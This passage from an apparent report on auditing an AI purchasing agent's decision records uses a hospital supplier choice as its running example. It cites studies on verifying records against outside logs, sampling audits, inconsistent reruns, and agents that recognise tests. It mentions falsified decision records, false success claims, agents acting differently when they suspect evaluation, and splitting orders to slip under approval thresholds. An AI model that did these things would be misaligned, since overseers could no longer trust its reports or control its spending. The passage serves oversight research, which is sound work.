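The hospital can check a record's statements about what happened, such as "I compared both suppliers' audits", against a log that the agent didn't write. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains why the log has to come from elsewhere. The paper includes a false record of a decision, with 15 altered values, that a reader could expose only by comparing it with another system's log. A bad decision is easier to catch when the record is honest, because a reader can apply the stated rule to the listed evidence and get a different answer.

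*EIO-Agents* (2026) automates that last step for safety reports on agents. Its software recalculates the recommendation from the evidence, so when someone changed "block" to "pass" by hand, three separate checks failed. This works where a fixed rule connects the evidence to the decision, so it would work for the hospital's minimum security standard but not for a judgement that $11,000 matters more than a recent audit.

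Reviewers have trouble finding the relevant part of a long log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. Eight models read each log up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked and cite the evidence for it. Given the plain log, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the logs to 42% on the longest.

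The researchers then used ordinary software to reorganise the logs. It grouped the entries into what the user had asked for, what the agent did and what it replied, sorted these groups by task, and linked each entry to its source. All eight models found more evidence this way, but still found it only 37% to 61% of the time. One model cited the right evidence more often but described the decisions slightly less well, so finding evidence didn't guarantee understanding.

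Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the plan had two goals, accuracy and recall, without ranking them. With the review, Codex asked the user which to prioritize, and the user chose accuracy. Codex hadn't raised the issue when it worked without the review, and an agent might otherwise settle this kind of tradeoff on its own. Five selected cases can't show how often the review would miss something or raise false alarms.

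Evidence links take up storage and reading time, and the hospital may have to keep confidential offers for years. If nobody opens the links, they only make the rationale look well supported. For example, a link to Alder's audit certificate looks reassuring next to "Alder is secure", even though the certificate is three years old. Having a model check the links may not help. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), models had to decide whether a task was complete. When the record contained a failed action and a false claim that it had succeeded, the models stopped work in 84% to 96% of cases, even though they also had an observation that contradicted the claim. The hospital should therefore have the model read the log before it sees the agent's account.

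One of Lumbroso's conventions requires an agent to state, in every report on finished work, what it did not verify. This takes very little effort, and if the agent writes "I did not ask either supplier for its breach history", a manager can easily see what to ask next. But the statement could also become a stock sentence at the end of every report.

### Choosing what to audit

Checking every record this way would take more time than the agent saves. Lumbroso suggests keeping records for all consequential choices and testing only a sample. The reruns are fairly cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edited versions of a prompt, at $1 to $2 in model fees, or less than a tenth of that if a cheaper model runs it. Rerunning an agent that reads twenty long offers would cost more, and someone at the hospital would still have to investigate the mismatches.

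If 5% of an agent's records contain a false condition, and the test always detects it, a random sample of 60 records has a 95% chance of catching at least one of those records. If only 1% do, the chance is about 45%. Random sampling is therefore good at finding habits but poor at finding a single disastrous purchase, so the hospital should also audit all of the agent's largest tradeoffs. It should measure their size by how much the agent gave up as well as how much it spent, or it will miss important choices, as Virginia's sentencing rules did.

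A published threshold gives the agent, or whoever configures it, a reason to split one order into two smaller ones that fall under the threshold. Auditing a few small purchases at random makes that less attractive. The audit becomes a formality if its results never affect what the agent may buy without asking.

### Agents that waver

The test assumes that the agent would make the same choice again if nothing changed, which often isn't true. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two open models identical clinical tasks five times each. One model, at a setting that allows more random variation, ordered something in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all of them. In 28 of those tasks the difference was clinical, such as a different dose or test. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers don't present these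 rates as typical. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found milder inconsistency, in which agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs.

A tester therefore has to compare rates, and small differences may be due to chance. If the agent picks Alder in 20 of 30 runs at the original price, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in another 30 runs at the new price. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses per version and counted an edit as having an effect only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They also discarded edits that changed several things at once. In one of their cleaner cases, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables.

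If the agent chooses one supplier 20 times and the other 10 times with nothing changed between runs, either the choice was close or the weight the agent gives each consideration varies from run to run. The hospital could not have learned this from a single rationale, and either explanation is a good reason to let a person decide.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that receives the same purchase again with a new price may guess that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers put a series of scenarios to a model playing a sceptical character, all in one continuous conversation. Its replies grew more suspicious as the conversation went on, and it eventually speculated that the researchers were testing whether its advice differed across scenarios, which is what a perturbation test does. Starting a new conversation for each scenario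 should help.

An agent may follow the rules only when it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though the size and direction of the change vary between models. It also reviews evidence that training on facts about evaluations may make models act more safely without mentioning a test. Searching the agent's reasoning for the word "test" is therefore not enough. The tester can use real past purchases, send them through the normal software and make only changes that a supplier might plausibly make. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real data for a related reason, because invented edits can produce combinations that never occur, such as medically impossible patients.

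### Decisions nobody can repeat

Some purchases can't be rerun. If the agent negotiated with Alder by email, its own messages shaped the offer, and Alder won't negotiate again for an audit. The developer may also have withdrawn the version of the model that made the choice, and testing a newer version would reveal the newer version's priorities. If the hospital saves the agent's instructions and everything it had read before deciding, a tester can still repeat the final choice without repeating the negotiation, as long as the model is available.

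A simulated copy of the outside world is another option, but its replies have to be realistic. The clinical benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used doesn't send an agent's orders to the record system. The agent gets a success message for every order, including some that the real system would have rejected, so it never has the chance to correct them. A simulated Birch that accepts any price would be equally unhelpful.

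When no rerun is possible, the hospital can still check the facts against the log and ask a second reader to predict the agent's choices from the record. It can also wait for prices or audits to change on their own. If Birch offers $46,000 at next year's renewal and nothing else important has changed, the agent's record implies that it should switch. This provides only one observation, and something else usually has changed, but it takes no extra work and the agent can't mistake a real renewal for a test.
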